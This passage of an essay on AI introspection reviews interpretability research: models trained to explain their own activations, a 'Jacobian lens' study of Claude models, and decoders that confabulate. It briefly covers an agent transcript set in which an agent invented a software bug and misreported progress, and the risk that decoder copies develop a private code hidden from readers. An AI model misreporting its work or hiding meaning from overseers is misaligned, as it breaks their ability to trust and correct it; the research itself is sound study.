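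To test whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, researchers trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. Each model received a feature from Llama-3.1-8B as if it were a word in its prompt. The researchers also tested the models on full activations, which combine many features and were not used in training.

| Model explaining Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing descriptions, out of 100 | Correlation for full activations |
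|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | .50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | .49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger relative | 74.1 | .34 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | .21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without the training | 40.1 | .43 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself much better than Qwen explained it and, on full activations, better than a relative almost nine times its size did. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of privileged access. But its predecessor explained it just as well, and Li and colleagues also found that models explained Llama-3.1-8B better the more closely their activations resembled its own. The advantage therefore seems to come from similarity. The predecessor received the same activations and could put them into words equally well, so Llama-3.1-8B had no access that its close relative lacked.

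The larger model was at a disadvantage partly because its activations have a different format. The researchers trained a converter between the two formats, which raised its correlation from .13 to the .34 shown in the table.

On the other two kinds of question, they compared only two trained models. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of replacing one of its own activations 64.0% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted it 54.1% of the time. On the questions about hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Similarity could explain these gaps too, because the comparison included no other model that closely resembled Qwen. On the hint questions, Qwen might also have worked out how it would answer without the hint, which doesn't require knowing how the hint affected it.

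Training made a large difference. Before training, Qwen got 5.0% of the questions about activations and 8.9% of those about hints exactly right. It predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true figure was about half. Self-explanation also needed little data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

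### Words a model is ready to say

A model might hold information that it could report but isn't prompted to. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such information in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call an activation pattern verbalizable if, averaged over many contexts, it makes the model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later.

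Suppose that strengthening a pattern raises the model's score for "spider" by 0.4 in one text, 0.2 in another and 0.3 in a third. The average is 0.3, so the pattern generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider". A pattern that had this effect only in one unusual text would average close to zero. The researchers calculated this average over 1,000 texts for every token the model can produce. The resulting tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

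When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time.

The pattern for "spider" might have worked only because it already contained some of the pattern for "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to compute the number of legs.

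They also tested whether the model's reports depend on these patterns. When they asked it to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping in the pattern for "rugby" changed the report to "rugby". They then split the model's activation pattern for a concept into the verbalizable part and the rest. The verbalizable part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation, yet swapping it put the new word among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers blocked its effect on the verbalizable part.

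The same patterns affect both what the model says and how it reasons, which is good evidence that some of its reports are grounded in its internal states. Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the contents of a "global workspace", part of a proposal from neuroscience that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences. Most of the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own models, though *J-Space*, a post on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

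### Processing that stays out of words

The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced its verbalizable pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model evidently had other information about the passage's language, which it used for writing but not for answering questions.

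A model can sometimes report the result of processing that normally runs without words. When the model continued a text with short lines, it broke its own lines at about the right width, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65", but did not change where the lines broke in the first task.

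A question can therefore make the length of a line available for report, but the length is a result, and the model hasn't reported how it counted. The same is true of silent reasoning. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. Like the uncle's surname, 21 and 42 are intermediate results, and they don't show how the model calculated them.

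The researchers also removed the ten strongest verbalizable patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, the model answered almost no two-step questions correctly, but it could still judge the sentiment or grammar of a text about as well as before. It did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could keep the intermediate results in the text.

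Verbalizable patterns never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in a model's activations. Much of the rest seems to be routine processing, such as tracking syntax, so this doesn't show that nine-tenths of the model's thoughts are beyond words. The lens also has limits. It can show only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and it doesn't show how the words in a list relate to each other. If some processing doesn't appear in the lens, the model may be unable to put it into words, or the lens may be unable to detect it.

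### How a tool can add its own story

Suppose a model reads that a visitor has left a dripping umbrella in the hall, and a decoder outputs "the model is thinking about rain." The decoder may have recovered the sentence about the umbrella from the activations and inferred the rain itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a reason decoders are hard to evaluate, along with their tendency to produce vague or fabricated descriptions. A better training method made the paper's decoders more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

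The decoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built has a similar weakness. They first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts, so it had learned what a sensible summary looks like before they trained it to help rebuild activations. This later training corrects a false detail only if the detail makes the rebuilt activation worse. If mentioning a king leads to nearly the same activation as mentioning his dynasty, the training barely penalizes the decoder for inventing the king. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) explores a richer reward, meant to credit information that rebuilding single activations misses.

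Rebuilding doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, either. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something else. The researchers discourage this by training on summaries first and penalizing drift from readable text. Their edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" is reassuring because its effect on the model's writing matched the ordinary meaning of the words.

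When a tool outputs only single words, people have to supply the interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The bridge appeared in the lens anyway, and in 82% of trials so did the word "damn". The researchers tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to follow the instruction, but they point out that the instruction alone may have produced the word.

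Training a model on explanations can also teach it to give plausible but false ones, depending on where the correct answers come from. When Li and colleagues asked whether Rome's activations would change "France" to "Italy", they got the correct answer from an experiment, so a plausible but false prediction was not rewarded. Descriptions of features are less reliable because they usually come from a person or a language model looking at texts in which the feature is most active. If someone labels a feature "city names" when it responds only to capitals, the training rewards the model for repeating the mistake. The existing descriptions in this study were imperfect, since the trained model's own descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better (.45 compared with .43). The risk would be greatest if people rewarded whichever explanations they found convincing.

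Training a model to talk about itself can also change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 only on its answers when interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and now had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the verbalizable patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. Training might therefore make a previously false self-description true. Li and colleagues avoided this complication by training a copy to explain the unchanged original, but the copy was then explaining the model as it was before training, not as it had become.

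### Knowing oneself by instrument

A developer could connect a decoder to a model and put the decoder's output into the model's prompt. If the output shows that the model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", the model can report this when a user asks about its plans. The report is accurate if the decoder is right. It is also indirectly grounded in the plan, since the plan affected the decoder's text and the text affected the report. But, as with an agent's log, any other model could learn as much from the same text, so the model learns about its plan as an outsider would.

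For many purposes this makes no difference. A person with diabetes is better off relying on a good glucose meter than on how she feels. A developer who only wants to know which rhyme a model will use next can likewise ignore how the model got that information.

The difference matters when the tool may be wrong. If the model only repeats the decoder's output, its report adds no evidence, and an engineer who treats it as confirmation is counting the same reading twice. A report produced by an internal route would be a second source of evidence. Agreement with the decoder would give her more reason to trust both, and disagreement would show her that at least one was wrong.

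Someone could also alter the readings or mix them up with another model's, as can happen with a log. An internal report can be wrong too, but Lindsey had to change Opus 4.1's activations to mislead it about what it had meant to say, whereas anyone who can edit the prompt can supply a false reading.

A reading can also become outdated because the model has read it, much as the button machine's predictions fail because it acts on them. For example, a model that reads that it is planning to rhyme with "rabbit" may reject the word as too obvious and use another.

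The line between an instrument and inner access isn't sharp, however. A developer could build the decoder into the network, so that it automatically passed its readings to later layers without putting them in the prompt. This would be the kind of extra connection that Chapman and Agre thought a mind would need to examine its own contents. The model would then have information about itself that someone reading the conversation lacked, and it would be odd to deny that this was introspection just because an engineer had added the connection. The self-explaining models that Li and colleagues trained do part of this. They use their own weights to put activations into words, but someone still has to choose an activation and show it to them.
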